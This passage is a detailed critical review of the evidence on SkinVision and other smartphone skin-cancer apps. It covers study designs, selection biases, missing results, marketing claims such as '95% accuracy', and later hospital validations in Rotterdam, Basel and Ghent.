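But when the app and the dermatologist disagree, the study counts the app as wrong, even though either could be right. If the app flags an early melanoma that the dermatologist thinks is harmless, the study records a false alarm. If the app gives a low risk rating to a harmless mole that the dermatologist wants to examine, the study records a miss. The study by Ngoo and colleagues is the extreme case. Their experts wanted an in-person consultation for 42 of the 57 lesions, but histology confirmed only one melanoma, which was in situ. An app could therefore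 have been recorded as missing most of the 42 without missing a cancer. The researchers also had to choose a cut-off for Dr Mole, an app that showed users their risk as a partly filled bar with no cut-off marked. They chose 72.5%, the point where sensitivity and specificity were equal.

The two Dutch studies are more informative because participants chose up to two lesions each to have checked. According to the abstract of the *BMJ* review, clinicians selected the lesions, but its table of studies shows that they did not in these two. Clinicians or researchers still took the photographs.

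Nabil and colleagues found that, at the pigmented lesion clinic, SkinVision gave a high-risk rating to two of the eight lesions that the dermatologist wanted to send for histology, a sensitivity of 25%. Specificity was 90%. At the skin cancer day, sensitivity was 67% and specificity was 61%. With only eight positive lesions at the clinic and nine at the skin cancer day, the sensitivities are too imprecise to show a difference between the two settings (the confidence intervals are 3% to 65% and 30% to 93%). The specificities are based on far more lesions, so the difference between them needs an explanation.

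The mix of lesions is a likely reason the two studies' results differed. The clinic's patients mostly came in with ordinary moles, while visitors to the skin cancer day had a wider range of lesions, including many warty seborrhoeic keratoses. Chung and colleagues report that the app rated 15 of 21 seborrhoeic keratoses high risk, compared with 15 of 54 ordinary moles. Different versions of SkinVision could also have contributed, but neither study reported which version it used.

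Agreement between the app and the dermatologists at the skin cancer day was close to chance, with a weighted kappa of 0.016. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if the two sets of ratings were unrelated, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The Dutch dermatologists' association commissioned the study, and dermatologists have a stake in the result because the app competes with their opinion. However, they rated the lesions without knowing the app's results. The setting did not allow anyone to check their diagnoses under a microscope (Chung, van der Sande and colleagues, 2019, *Poor agreement between the automated risk assessment of a smartphone application*, the English version of the paper).

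### How 90 missing results change the answer

At the skin cancer day, the app gave no rating for 90 of the 199 lesions (45%) that the 125 visitors pointed out. A researcher tried up to five times to photograph each lesion, but never got a picture of these 90 that the app could analyse. Chung and colleagues suggest that the failure rate may have been higher than in earlier studies because members of the public had picked the lesions.

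The dermatologists assessed all 199 lesions, so their ratings show how the exclusions affected the results. They rated 21 lesions malignant or premalignant. The app analysed nine of these and rated six high risk, which gives the 67%. The other 12 were among the 90 the app failed to analyse. The dermatologists put the remaining 178 lesions in lower categories, and the app analysed 100 of them, rating 61 low or medium risk.

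What the 90 failures do to the accuracy figures depends on how one counts them:

| Treatment of the 90 failures | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published comparison | 6 of 9 (67%) | 61 of 100 (61%) |
| Counted as "no warning" | 6 of 21 (29%) | 139 of 178 (78%) |
| Counted as a warning | 18 of 21 (86%) | 61 of 178 (34%) |
| Counted as an error in every case | 6 of 21 (29%) | 61 of 178 (34%) |

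The first row is the published result and covers only the people for whom the app worked. The second row covers users who give up after five attempts and forget about it, and the third covers users who take the failure as a reason to see a doctor. The last row is the strict "intention to diagnose" count. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because the study did not track what people did next. Real users would probably split between the second and third rows.

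The failures included nine of the 15 basal cell carcinomas that the dermatologists diagnosed and the only melanoma they found that day, a slow-growing in situ form called lentigo maligna. The 29% sensitivity therefore reflects problems with the camera and the image checks at least as much as problems with the algorithm.

This arithmetic does not apply to every study. In the Pittsburgh test, app 1 gave no result for six lesions, but none was a melanoma, so its sensitivity is 70% whether or not they are counted. Exclusions matter when there are many of them or when they are mainly cancers. Freeman and colleagues thought exclusions might have inflated the results of six of the nine studies. Calculating by how much requires the diagnoses of the excluded lesions, and the Cochrane reviewers found that neither of their two studies had described them.

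### Two apps with nearly the same name

The *BMJ* corrected the review 15 days after publishing it. The original abstract by Freeman and colleagues had reported that an app called SkinScan detected none of five melanomas and was one of two apps then on sale in Europe with a CE mark. The app on sale was skinScan, made by TeleSkin. The SkinScan that Chadwick and colleagues had tested in 2014 was an unrelated product, the forerunner of SkinVision.

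In their corrected text, Freeman and colleagues state that they found no peer-reviewed study of TeleSkin's skinScan. The correction removed a very bad result from the app's record but left it with no published evidence in its favour. They reattributed that result to SkinVision, which raised the number of SkinVision studies in the abstract from two to three. Their conclusions did not change.

### What the reviewers had to infer

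People did not photograph their own lesions in any of the nine studies, so Freeman and colleagues were inferring from the studies' methods when they predicted that accuracy would be poorer in everyday use.

There is strong reason to expect that untrained people photographing their own skin would fail at least as often as the clinicians and researchers did. Even with practice and up to ten attempts, the clinicians and researchers struggled to get clear pictures of large lesions, ulcerated lesions, lesions in skin folds and lesions on tanned skin. It is also reasonable to expect lower sensitivity, given how the original SkinVision algorithm performed in Eindhoven. Specificity is harder to predict, because users may photograph many plain moles that an app gets right or many warty growths that it gets wrong, and the two Dutch studies support different predictions.

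The reviews also had no evidence on false reassurance, their main concern. A study that recruits patients at a dermatology clinic misses people who cancel a doctor's appointment after an app gives them a low-risk result.

Freeman and colleagues mainly concluded that people should not rely on the apps to catch every skin cancer. That standard is too strict, since the Munich dermatologists missed four of 26 melanomas and dermatologists are still useful. The better-supported criticism is that the makers had not produced the evidence needed to show how many cancers their apps miss, and that the errors in existing studies mostly favoured the apps.

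The reviews may have judged outdated software. The studies did not specify which version of an algorithm they had tested, and SkinVision had released a new one by October 2018, when it had more than 900,000 users according to *Development of smartphone apps*, an account of the app's history. The same limitation applies to older results cited in an app's favour. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, a 2026 survey of the field, still cites the review when advising against apps as standalone diagnostic tools. Later in 2019, after the reviewers had finished their search, the company responded with a study of the new algorithm that reported a sensitivity of 95%.

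## How SkinVision's 95% sensitivity figure was produced

The 95% figure comes from a single paper, *Accuracy of a smartphone application for triage of skin lesions* (Udrea, Mitra and colleagues, 2019). The paper reported that SkinVision's new algorithm flagged 271 of 285 cancers and premalignant lesions, a sensitivity of 95.1%. It correctly rated 4,698 of 6,000 harmless lesions as low or medium risk, a specificity of 78.3%. Earlier versions had reached sensitivities of 73% in Munich and 80% in Eindhoven.

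The researchers took most of the cancers from the two hospital studies and all the harmless lesions from the app's own users, and recruited nobody for this study. Andreea Udrea, the lead author, worked for SkinVision. One of the seven co-authors occasionally advised the company and another had a research grant from it, according to the disclosures in *Development of Smartphone Apps for Skin Cancer Risk Assessment* (de Carvalho, Noels and colleagues, 2019), which five of the eight wrote.

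### What the algorithm learned from

Earlier versions of SkinVision applied rules written by its developers. The new version was trained on 131,873 photographs that 31,449 users took between January 2016 and August 2018. A dermatologist had rated each one, and the researchers chose the photographs so that half were high risk and half low risk.

The software uses a neural network to separate the lesion from the skin around it, and a second program to erase nearby hair and freckles. It then measures 24 features of the lesion's colour, texture and shape. A support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups from examples, uses those measurements to classify the photograph as high-risk or low-risk. The developers chose the settings that gave the highest sensitivity while keeping specificity at 80% or more.

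The ratings in the training set were opinions about photographs, not diagnoses, so the algorithm learned to recognise lesions that would worry a dermatologist who saw them in a photograph. That is a sensible aim for an app that tells people whether to see a doctor, but the algorithm will tend to miss the melanomas that dermatologists also miss in photographs. The same kind of rating helped decide which users' melanomas were eligible for the test.

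The researchers also excluded user photographs of the two darkest skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, of lesions under nails, on mucous membranes or close to scars, and of skin with tattoos or open ulcers. The results for users therefore don't cover these cases.

### Where the 285 cancers came from

The paper reports how the algorithm did on each group of cancers, partly in its flowcharts and partly in a footnote:

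| Source of the lesions | Lesions | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich clinic, melanomas | 40 | 37 | 92.5% |
| Eindhoven clinic, melanomas | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Eindhoven clinic, other cancers and premalignant lesions | 147 | 143 | 97.3% |
| All clinic lesions | 195 | 188 | 96.4% |
| App users, melanomas | 90 | 83 | 92.2% |
| Total | 285 | 271 | 95.1% |

Every lesion in the table had a histological diagnosis, unlike in several earlier studies. The researchers also included the 14 Munich melanomas that Maier and colleagues had excluded. They left out only three clinic cancers, all basal cell carcinomas with poor images. Counting those as misses would lower the sensitivity to 94.1%. Removing the 32 premalignant lesions, all of which the algorithm flagged, would lower it to 94.5%. Excluding poor images and counting premalignant lesions as cancer therefore raised the figure very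 little.

The Munich clinic had taken at least three photographs of each mole, and the old algorithm had sometimes given conflicting ratings to photographs of the same mole. Udrea and colleagues tested 285 images, one for each mole, but do not explain in their methods section how they chose which photograph to use.

The 97.3% is based on 147 lesions from one Dutch hospital, where a dermatologist took the photographs. By October 2018 users had sent SkinVision biopsy reports for 137 basal cell and 23 squamous cell carcinomas, but the test included none of these. The study therefore has no results for the most common skin cancers from photographs that people took themselves.

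### How the missed melanomas drop out

The 90 melanomas from users are the part of the test closest to the way people use the app. Between October 2016 and October 2018, the app handled 437,531 assessments from about 200,000 users, and the company's dermatologists reviewed them all. SkinVision then sent messages asking about the diagnosis for 48,547 of them, including 33,538 that the app had rated high risk and 15,009 that it had rated lower but a dermatologist thought more serious. The company received 3,806 diagnoses, 338 of them with a biopsy report. The reports included 178 melanomas, which the researchers divided at random, using 90 for testing and 88 for training.

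Nobody asked about the other roughly 389,000 assessments, which included 3,701 that had failed for poor image quality. When the app and the dermatologist both classed a melanoma as harmless, the user got no message and had no reason to send in a biopsy report if a doctor found the cancer a year later.

Suppose 100 users have a melanoma, and the app flags 80. If the company asks only those 80 for their biopsy results, it never learns of the 20 melanomas the app missed, so an app with 80% sensitivity appears to have 100%. If a dermatologist's review catches 12 of those 20, the company can learn of 92 melanomas, and the app's apparent sensitivity is 80 out of 92, or 87%, which is still above the true 80%. Collecting more data in the same way would not reveal the eight melanomas that both the app and the dermatologist missed.

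The new algorithm could miss melanomas in this study because it was re-rating photographs that an older version or a dermatologist had already flagged. It missed seven of the 90 melanomas, which gives a sensitivity of 92.2%, but that figure covers only melanomas that had already been flagged.

The gap between this figure and the sensitivity for all users' melanomas depends on how many melanomas went unnoticed, which nobody knows. These examples are hypothetical and assume that the new algorithm would also miss the unnoticed melanomas that the old one missed. If one in ten went unnoticed, the 90 melanomas would represent 100, and the new algorithm's sensitivity for users would be 83%. If one in five did, the 90 would represent about 112, and the sensitivity would be 74%. Adding those 22 misses to the whole test set would lower the overall sensitivity from 95.1% to 88%.

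The melanomas from users did not inflate the overall sensitivity. Leaving them out would raise it from 95.1% to 96.4%. The algorithm missed ten melanomas in total, but the paper's footnote shows that only three of these came from the clinics, where it caught 45 of 48.

The selection weakens another of the paper's claims even more. Udrea and colleagues noted that the algorithm was about as sensitive on users' melanomas as on clinic melanomas, and took this as a sign that accuracy is "not necessarily lower" when lay people take the pictures. But a user's melanoma could enter the comparison only if it looked suspicious in the user's own photograph, so any that were too blurred, too pale or too badly framed to worry anyone were left out. The two sensitivities, 92% and 94%, might be this close even if many cancers did not look suspicious in home photographs.

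### Clinic cancers and users' harmless moles

The algorithm's sensitivity on the clinic cancers was 96% without any help from users, so what else it would have flagged in the same clinics matters more. The study does not show this because its specificity comes from different people.

The two hospitals had supplied 231 harmless lesions with histological diagnoses, 155 from Munich and 76 from Eindhoven. Doctors had thought these worth removing or sampling, so they were the harmless lesions most likely to resemble cancer. Udrea and colleagues excluded them all, arguing that clinic studies contain mainly high-risk lesions and may be a poor guide to specificity. That is fair, since most app users' moles are more ordinary, but the same objection applies to using the clinics' cancers to estimate sensitivity for app users.

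Without results for the 231 lesions, it is impossible to tell how much of the new algorithm's success came from recognising cancer and how much from flagging almost anything that looked odd. An algorithm that flagged odd-looking lesions could catch 96% of clinic cancers and still rate 78% of ordinary moles as low risk. The previous version showed some of this tendency in Eindhoven, where recalibration raised both its sensitivity and its false alarms. A table of results for the 231 lesions would have largely answered the question.

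The way the 6,000 harmless lesions were chosen also favoured the app, to a limited extent. They came from 65,747 assessments in June, July and August 2018. The researchers excluded 1,161 with poor images and 7,415 that a dermatologist had rated high risk, then drew 6,000 at random from the remaining 57,171. Many of the 7,415 were presumably harmless lesions that looked alarming, and excluding them meant the app could not be marked wrong for rating them high risk.

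In the worst case, where all 7,415 were harmless and the algorithm flagged every one, its specificity for that summer's users would have been 69% instead of 78%. The real figure would lie between the two, provided the dermatologists were right about the rest.

A dermatologist working for SkinVision rated each of the 6,000 low risk from the user's photograph alone. (The methods section mentions one dermatologist, while a note under the results mentions two.) No pathologist examined any of them, and no doctor saw the lesions in person, so a few may well have been melanomas. These would hardly change the specificity, since six would be only 0.1% of the 6,000. But they could inflate the sensitivity, because any melanoma that both the dermatologist and the algorithm took for a harmless mole counted as a correct result instead of a miss.

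The confidence interval for the specificity, 77.2% to 79.3%, does not account for how the cases were selected. It is narrow because there were 6,000 cases, and it would have been just as narrow if the dermatologists had chosen only the most obviously benign moles.

### Whether the developers had used the clinic images before

The developers had already used many of the test images, though not to train this algorithm. The new test used 155 cancers and premalignant lesions from Eindhoven. Thissen and colleagues had kept only 35 such lesions for testing the previous version, so at least 120 of the 155 must have come from the set the developers had used for calibration. The Munich images had served as a test set twice.

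Udrea and colleagues report that the new algorithm was trained entirely on users' photographs, so it did not learn directly from the clinic images. This was a real but incomplete safeguard, because the developers had worked with the Munich and Eindhoven images for years. People who choose features and settings with familiar images in mind can fit software to those images without adding them to the training data. The size of any such effect is unknown. Testing the algorithm on images of new cancers from a third hospital would have removed the doubt.

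The methods section also omits two smaller details. The first is which images the developers used to measure sensitivity and specificity while they adjusted the classifier. These were probably not images of the 6,000 test lesions, since specificity on those was below the 80% minimum. The second is whether the researchers kept other photographs of the 90 test melanomas out of the training set, which contained about four pictures per user. If a user had photographed the same melanoma several times, the algorithm might have been trained on one picture and tested on another.

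### The criticism, and what the authors conceded

Freeman and colleagues discussed the study in their *BMJ* review, although it appeared too late to be one of the nine they included. They thought that collecting malignant and harmless lesions from different sources had probably introduced bias. They also objected that a dermatologist had already rated the users' melanomas high-risk and the app had rated them high or moderate, which would inflate the sensitivity if these melanomas were easier to identify. The study's flowchart suggests a slightly looser filter, since it includes messages to users whose lesions the app had rated low. The objection still applies, because the study included only users' melanomas that the app or a dermatologist had flagged.

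Three of the same reviewers then sent the journal that had published the study a letter titled *Sensitivity and specificity of SkinVision are likely to have been overestimated* (Deeks, Dinnes and Williams, 2020). A year later, in *AI-based smartphone apps for risk assessment of skin cancer need more evaluation*, Matin and Dinnes (2021) called 95% "an impressive headline result" and cited the letter for the serious flaws underlying it.

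*Clinical and technical evidence*, part of a briefing from NICE, the body that assesses treatments and tests for the NHS, lists mixing the sources as a strength because it produced a larger dataset. A larger dataset reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for the differences between the groups, which are the problem here. NICE did note that the harmless lesions had no histology and that follow-up of users was incomplete.

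Matin and Dinnes also calculated how often the app's warnings would be right in the general population. Assuming 95% sensitivity, 80% specificity and the UK's yearly rate of non-melanoma skin cancer (257 new cases per 100,000 people), they found that only 1.2% of warnings would be right, with about 20,000 false warnings for every 100,000 users. The 1.2% figure is too pessimistic for people who open the app because a particular spot worries them. The calculation also uses one year's new cases in place of all the cancers present.

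SkinVision's own records allow a rough alternative estimate. Users reported 911 cancers and premalignant lesions in response to the 48,547 messages, but more than nine in ten did not reply. If none of those who did not reply had a cancer or premalignant lesion, about 2% of the messages concerned one. If the people who replied were typical, the figure was 24%, though someone with a cancer has more reason to reply. The range is this wide because the company knew so little about the users who did not reply.

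The paper acknowledges much of this. It states that the researchers could not calculate the true predictive values without following up every user, that nobody had confirmed the harmless lesions by histology, and that dermatologists might have passed the more obviously harmless ones. It also acknowledges that users may not know which lesions are dangerous or be able to see them all. In a MedicalResearch.com interview, *Smart Phone App Uses Machine Learning To Triage Skin Cancers*, the team recommended tests in the general population because "the actual usage scenario can be quite different from the medical setup".

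The paper's concessions do not cover the melanomas that both the app and its dermatologists missed. The paper describes the rule for sending messages, but its discussion treats the users' melanomas as real-life evidence and never mentions how the rule would affect sensitivity. It concludes that the algorithm "has a high sensitivity" but that its specificity needs improvement.

### From 95% sensitivity to "95% accuracy"

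In July 2019, de Carvalho and colleagues stated in their abstract that the latest version of SkinVision had 95% sensitivity for detecting skin cancer. The study behind that figure had not yet been published, and they noted under one of their tables that the manuscript was still under peer review. They described the sources of the test lesions and included the flowcharts in their appendix, but the abstract gave only a finished result.

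The press release went further in its headline, published by DigitalHealth.London as *New study finds SkinVision detects 95% of skin cancer*, which doesn't distinguish the 285 cancers in the test from all the cancers that users might have. SkinVision was a member of DigitalHealth.London's programme for health technology companies. The text mentions that the cancers came from two earlier studies and the user database, and that Erasmus MC, the Rotterdam hospital involved, was preparing a prospective study. It calls the harmless lesions "6,000 clinically-validated cases", which few readers would take to mean that a dermatologist had looked at a photograph. It doesn't explain how the company learned of users' melanomas.

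The release also compared the app with general practitioners, describing its 95% sensitivity and 78% specificity as "well above that of a GP, with a sensitivity of 60%". The GP figure appears to come from British and Dutch studies, which de Carvalho and colleagues cite as showing a sensitivity below 60% among GPs without special training. Those GPs had not assessed the 285 lesions in SkinVision's test, and a direct comparison would require the app and GPs to assess the same lesions. The release gave no specificity for GPs, so readers could not tell whether the app or GPs raised more false alarms.

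The trade press and academic writers repeated the 95% figure. HealthExec's *Skin cancer may be diagnosable by algorithmic smartphone app* reported that the app had "proven quite capable", but added that it was less good at ruling cancer out. *Skin Lesion Analysis and Cancer Detection Based on Machine/Deep Learning Techniques*, a survey of the technical literature, lists 95% and 78% beside the app's 900,000 users without describing the test that produced them.

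On the *Research* page of its website, SkinVision attributes the 95% sensitivity and 78% specificity to the "SkinVision Service". The service includes a dermatologist's review of the photographs, but the study measured the algorithm alone. The review might catch some of the algorithm's misses and correct some of its false alarms, which could make the service more accurate than the algorithm, but the study did not test this. SkinVision does label the study as retrospective on the page, and describes both figures as above the current standard of care.

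On another page, SkinVision tells customers that the app has "up to 95% sensitivity" and then "95% accuracy in less than a minute". The second claim is wrong by the study's own numbers. Accuracy normally means the share of all results that are correct, and the algorithm was right about 4,969 of the study's 6,285 lesions, or 79%. Few real users have cancer, so accuracy among them would also be close to the specificity. A customer who reads "95% accuracy" would expect one wrong result in 20, but the study found about one in five.

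SkinVision has also since quoted a lower figure than 95%, saying in its reply to a later hospital test in Ghent that the app's sensitivity in recent validations was "around 90%".

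## Hospital tests of the same app in Rotterdam, Basel and Ghent

Since the study that produced the 95.1% figure, three hospital teams have tested SkinVision on newly recruited patients. All three measured a lower sensitivity, between 83% and 87%. *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App* (Sangers, Reeder and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test, at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and a second Dutch hospital. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (Jahn, Navarini and colleagues, 2022) reports the second, by University Hospital Basel in Switzerland. Researchers at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium published the third in early 2026.

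In these studies, doctors assessed the lesions regardless of the app's rating, so cancers that the app missed could be counted. Many such misses among the app's users could not be identified in the 2019 study.

| | Rotterdam | Basel | Ghent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected | January to August 2020 | January to June 2021 | 2021 to 2023 |
| Patients | 372 with a suspicious lesion | 114 at raised risk of melanoma | 1,458 with a worrying lesion |
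| Lesions analysed | 785 | 1,204, all pigmented | One or two per patient |
| Phones | iPhone and Android | iPhone SE | Mostly one type |
| What the app should flag | Cancers and premalignant lesions | Melanomas | Skin cancers |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 86.9% (82.3% to 90.7%) | 83% (36% to 99.6%) | 83% |

The Basel interval, calculated here from the study's counts, is so wide because the patients had only six melanomas between them.

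### Rotterdam: one study, four specificities

The Dutch team ran the app at the hospital, after a dermatologist had diagnosed the lesion but before the histology results came back. The reference standard was histology where available and the dermatologist's diagnosis otherwise. SkinVision funded the study through an unrestricted grant but had no part in its design, analysis or writing.

The patients had 418 suspicious lesions, and the researchers also tested 367 harmless ones as controls. The published percentages imply that 275 of the suspicious lesions were cancerous or premalignant, and that the app flagged 239 of these and missed 36. The other 143 suspicious lesions were harmless.

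On its page for doctors, SkinVision's *Advancing Skin Cancer Detection with Clinical Evidence*, the company summarises this study as 785 lesions, 86.9% sensitivity and 80.1% specificity. The study's overall specificity was 70.4%. The 80.1% is also a genuine result, but it covers only the 367 controls. The study in fact yields four specificities for the same software, depending on which harmless lesions one counts:

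| Harmless lesions counted | Specificity (95% confidence interval) | False warnings per 1,000 harmless lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Controls only | 80.1% (75.7% to 84.1%) | 199 |
| Controls and suspicious lesions together | 70.4% (66.2% to 74.3%) | 296 |
| Suspicious lesions only | 45.5% (about 37% to 54%) | 545 |
| Lesions with histology only | 32.9% (22.9% to 44.2%) | 671 |

The more a harmless lesion had worried a doctor, the more likely the app was to flag it, a pattern known as the spectrum effect. Among lesions that went to a pathologist, the app flagged 89.8% of the cancers and premalignant lesions, but also two-thirds of the harmless ones.

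The 70.4% specificity is an average that depends on how many controls the researchers included. With equal numbers of controls and suspicious harmless lesions, it would have been 63%. It therefore does not describe any particular group of users, and quoting the subgroups instead has some merit. Someone who photographs every ordinary mole on their arms should expect a specificity near 80%. For someone who opens the app because a spot has changed, it may be closer to 45%. SkinVision quotes only the higher figure and does not say that it applies to a subgroup.

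The 2019 study excluded 231 harmless clinic lesions, so it did not show how its algorithm would have rated them. The Rotterdam version in the last row was different software, but its result suggests that an app can do well on users' ordinary moles and still flag most of the harmless lesions that doctors remove.

Sensitivity also varied, from 91.0% on the iPhone to 83.0% on the Android phone, while specificity was similar (69.0% and 71.5%). *Kunnen we AI inzetten voor het beoordelen van verdachte huidafwijkingen?* ("Can we use AI to assess suspicious skin lesions?"), a 2025 talk by Wakkee, one of the study's authors, gives confidence intervals for sensitivity of 84.9% to 95.3% for the iPhone and 75.7% to 88.8% for Android. The widths of these intervals are consistent with each lesion being counted on only one phone. If so, some of the difference in sensitivity could come from the lesions rather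 than the phones. The app caught a higher proportion of cancers in skin folds than on smooth skin (92.9% against 84.2%) but raised more false alarms there (specificity of 56.6% against 72.0%).

Wakkee's slides list 862 suspicious and 654 benign lesions for this study, 1,516 in all, which is nearly twice the 785 in the published analysis. The slides do not explain the difference of 444 suspicious and 287 benign lesions. The app may have failed on many photographs, or the larger totals may count something else, such as repeat pictures of one lesion. If these lesions were excluded, and the suspicious ones included cancers at the same rate as those analysed, counting all of those cancers as misses would cut the sensitivity to 42%. That is a worst case, and nothing in the slides suggests it is likely.

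Even without that worry, a sensitivity of 86.9% is well below 95.1%. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because by 2020 SkinVision had replaced the app's support vector machine with a convolutional neural network, which learns visual patterns directly from labelled images. One would expect newer software to do better, and its specificity on ordinary moles was about the same as before (80.1% on the controls, against 78.3% on users' moles in 2019). The lower sensitivity is therefore probably due more to the change in how researchers chose the lesions than to the new software, but these two studies are not enough to separate the causes.

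### Basel: 224 warnings and six melanomas

Jahn and colleagues compared the app with dermatologists at checking a person's moles one after another. Of their 114 patients, 59 had already had a melanoma. The other 55 were at high risk for reasons such as having at least 100 moles or a strong family history. The team excluded people with the two darkest skin types.

A dermatologist first examined each patient with a dermatoscope, a lighted skin magnifier. Trained staff then used version 6.8.1 of SkinVision to photograph every pigmented lesion of 3 mm or more, along with any smaller suspicious ones. Two hospital machines that photograph the whole body, one in two dimensions and one in three, also scored the lesions from dermatoscope images. Surgeons removed lesions that the dermatologist judged suspicious or that either machine scored as suspicious, usually no more than two per visit. They did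 not operate on the basis of a warning from the app alone.

| Assessor | Lesions flagged, of 1,204 | Melanomas flagged, of 6 | Specificity on 55 harmless lesions with histology |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkinVision | 224 (18.6%) | 5 | 60.0% |
| 2D machine | 47 (3.9%) | 5 | 40.0% |
| 3D machine | 39 (3.2%) | 5 | 63.6% |
| Dermatologists | 9 (0.7%) | 5 | 92.7% |

SkinVision and the dermatologists each missed one melanoma. The one SkinVision missed was at an early stage and 0.9 mm thick. The dermatologists gave nine warnings to find their five melanomas, while the app gave 224.

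The paper's title calls this over-detection, meaning that the app flags harmless lesions as suspicious. Overdiagnosis is a separate problem, in which a test finds real cancers that would never have caused harm. If the lesions without histology were all harmless, the app's specificity across the whole study was 82%, close to the result for the Rotterdam controls. But these patients had more than ten lesions each on average, so an error rate of 18% per lesion produced about two warnings per patient. A specificity that sounds tolerable for one mole gives a bad result for someone who checks all of them, as an anxious person at high risk might well do.

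The last column of the table makes the machines look worse than they were. Their warnings led to surgery, so the 55 harmless lesions include many that they had wrongly flagged. SkinVision was not penalized in this way because its warnings did not lead to surgery. The dermatologists also had an advantage, because their opinion was part of the reference standard for lesions without histology. That advantage was probably small, since few melanomas are likely to have been missed by a dermatologist and both machines.

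Two of the paper's figures overstate the case against the app. One is a sensitivity of 41.3%, which the abstract gives as the lower end of the app's range. According to the paper's counts, this is the result of SkinVision flagging 31 of 75 lesions that the dermatologist or at least one machine had flagged, or that otherwise fell outside the clearly benign group. At most six of the 75 were known melanomas, so the 41.3% mostly measures agreement with other assessors about harmless moles.

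The other is an estimate that the app might lead to 259 removals for each melanoma found. Jahn and colleagues took a published figure of 9.6 removals per melanoma for dermatologists and multiplied it by 27, their ratio of the app's warnings to the dermatologists'. The unrounded counts give a ratio of 25. More importantly, five of the app's 224 warnings were for melanomas, so removing every lesion it flagged would have meant about 45 removals per melanoma. The app also sends people to a doctor, who would decline to remove most of what it flags. The more likely harm is many unnecessary appointments.

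The patients and dermatologists rated their trust in the app without knowing its results, which the researchers withheld because so many were false positives. Even so, no patient wanted to be assessed by the app alone.

### Ghent: the largest of the three

The Ghent trial, ARTIS, set out to test whether SkinVision can pick out lesions that need urgent medical advice, according to one version of its public registration, Ghent University Hospital's *ARTIficial Intelligence-based Smartphone Application for Skin Cancer Detection*. Patients could join if they had a new or changing mole, a mole unlike their others, or a lesion that was growing fast or would not heal. The team planned to enrol 2,500 people in what Ghent University Hospital's *Smartphone app for detecting skin cancer* describes as a "real-life setting". The team's later economic analysis, *Cost-Effectiveness of an AI-Based Smartphone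 App* (Meertens, Willems and colleagues, 2025), reports that 1,458 were included.

SkinVision's *Response to media coverage about the study by UZ Gent* gives the 83% sensitivity, which the company calls "a solid result", but does not give the specificity.

The registration also included a planned estimate for the general population, assuming that 1% of people have skin cancer. This would fill a gap, because a review cited in Wakkee's talk started from 14,224 studies of AI for skin cancer and found only two with data from a clinical setting where the disease is uncommon. Combining Ghent's sensitivity with Rotterdam's specificities gives a rough estimate. Among 10,000 people with one lesion each, 100 would have cancer, and the app would flag 83 of them and miss 17. It would also give about 1,970 false warnings if the harmless lesions were like the Rotterdam controls, or 5,400 if they were like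 the suspicious ones. A warning would be right once in 25 times in the first case and once in 66 in the second.

Meertens and colleagues modelled outcomes for Belgian adults with and without the app. In their model, standard care detects 87% of melanomas and care with the app detects 60%. The rates are 91% and 59% for basal cell carcinoma, and 92% and 71% for squamous cell carcinoma. These rates describe a whole sequence of care, so they are not the app's sensitivity for each cancer.

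The app did save money. The melanoma route cost €419 with it and €536 without it, or roughly €430 saved for each melanoma missed. Few health services would accept that exchange. The savings for the other two cancers were only a few euros. However, the model compares the app with standard care, so it is less informative about people who would otherwise have ignored the spot.

### How well the company's reply holds up

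SkinVision argued that the Ghent result understates how the app performs for its users. Its reply makes four points, and they differ in strength.

The company describes the Ghent patients as a high-risk population in an academic clinic, with more atypical lesions than an ordinary practice sees. This helps explain the app's specificity, as the Rotterdam figures show. But it does little to explain the missed cancers, because the spectrum effect usually makes a test more sensitive in a specialist clinic. The patients also resemble the app's customers more than the company suggests, because a new, changing or non-healing spot is also what leads people to download the app.

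Some of the Ghent photographs showed skin that the instructions exclude, such as areas with heavy hair. Leaving those out would be fair in a test of the app used as SkinVision instructs, but users may not follow the instructions. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor and colleagues, 2023), a study of Dutch insurance data, describes an automatic check for sharpness, centring and whether the lesion stands out, but does not mention one for hair. Users who photograph their scalps anyway are exposed to the same errors, while those who follow the instructions get no rating, which leaves a melanoma under the hair unchecked. The reply does not state how many photographs were affected, so readers can't tell whether removing them would change the 83% by a tenth of a point or by several points.

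The team also used mainly one type of smartphone, which limits how far the result applies to other phones. But the result would understate the app's accuracy only if that phone was worse than the ones most people own. SkinVision does not name the phone. If it was an iPhone, the Rotterdam results would suggest that the app scores below 83% on Android phones. Whichever model it was, people who own it presumably get the accuracy measured in Ghent.

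The company's best argument is that the software has improved. The data are from 2021 to 2023, and SkinVision has updated the model several times since. Improvement is plausible given how fast image recognition has advanced, but the company offers little evidence of it. Its reply gives a sensitivity of "around 90%" in recent validations and cites no study. Its page for doctors gives 91% to 96%, with a specificity of 89%, again without citing a study or describing the lesions. Given the Rotterdam results, a specificity figure means very little without a description of the harmless lesions tested.

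SkinVision adds that Belgians made more than 100,000 skin checks with the app in 2025, which led to hundreds of confirmed cancer diagnoses. The people diagnosed may well have benefited, but the number of diagnoses doesn't measure the app's sensitivity because it leaves out the cancers that the app rated low risk.

### Results for software that has since changed

The objection that a study tested old software applies to almost any published test. The Rotterdam team finished collecting data in August 2020 and published in July 2022. The Basel study was published just over a year after its last patient, and the Ghent study more than two years after. A company can retrain a neural network and release it in far less time. In a long study, the software may even change while patients are still enrolling, and the result is then an average over several versions unless the researchers record which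 version rated each lesion. Of the three studies, Basel's has the clearest version label, 6.8.1, but an app's version number does not necessarily identify the algorithm behind it.

Old results are also cited as evidence for newer software. Smak Gregoor and colleagues credit SkinVision's neural network with a sensitivity of 87% to 95% and a specificity of 70% to 78%. The upper figures match the 2019 study, which used a support vector machine for classification. SkinVision still features the 2020 Rotterdam data on its page for doctors while discounting the later Ghent data as out of date. Age is a reason for caution about both datasets, not only the less favourable Ghent data.

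Researchers cannot realistically repeat a full hospital study for every release of the app. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a sensitivity of 90% from one of 83%, they would need about 370 cancers in each of two separate studies. The Rotterdam study had 275, even counting premalignant lesions.

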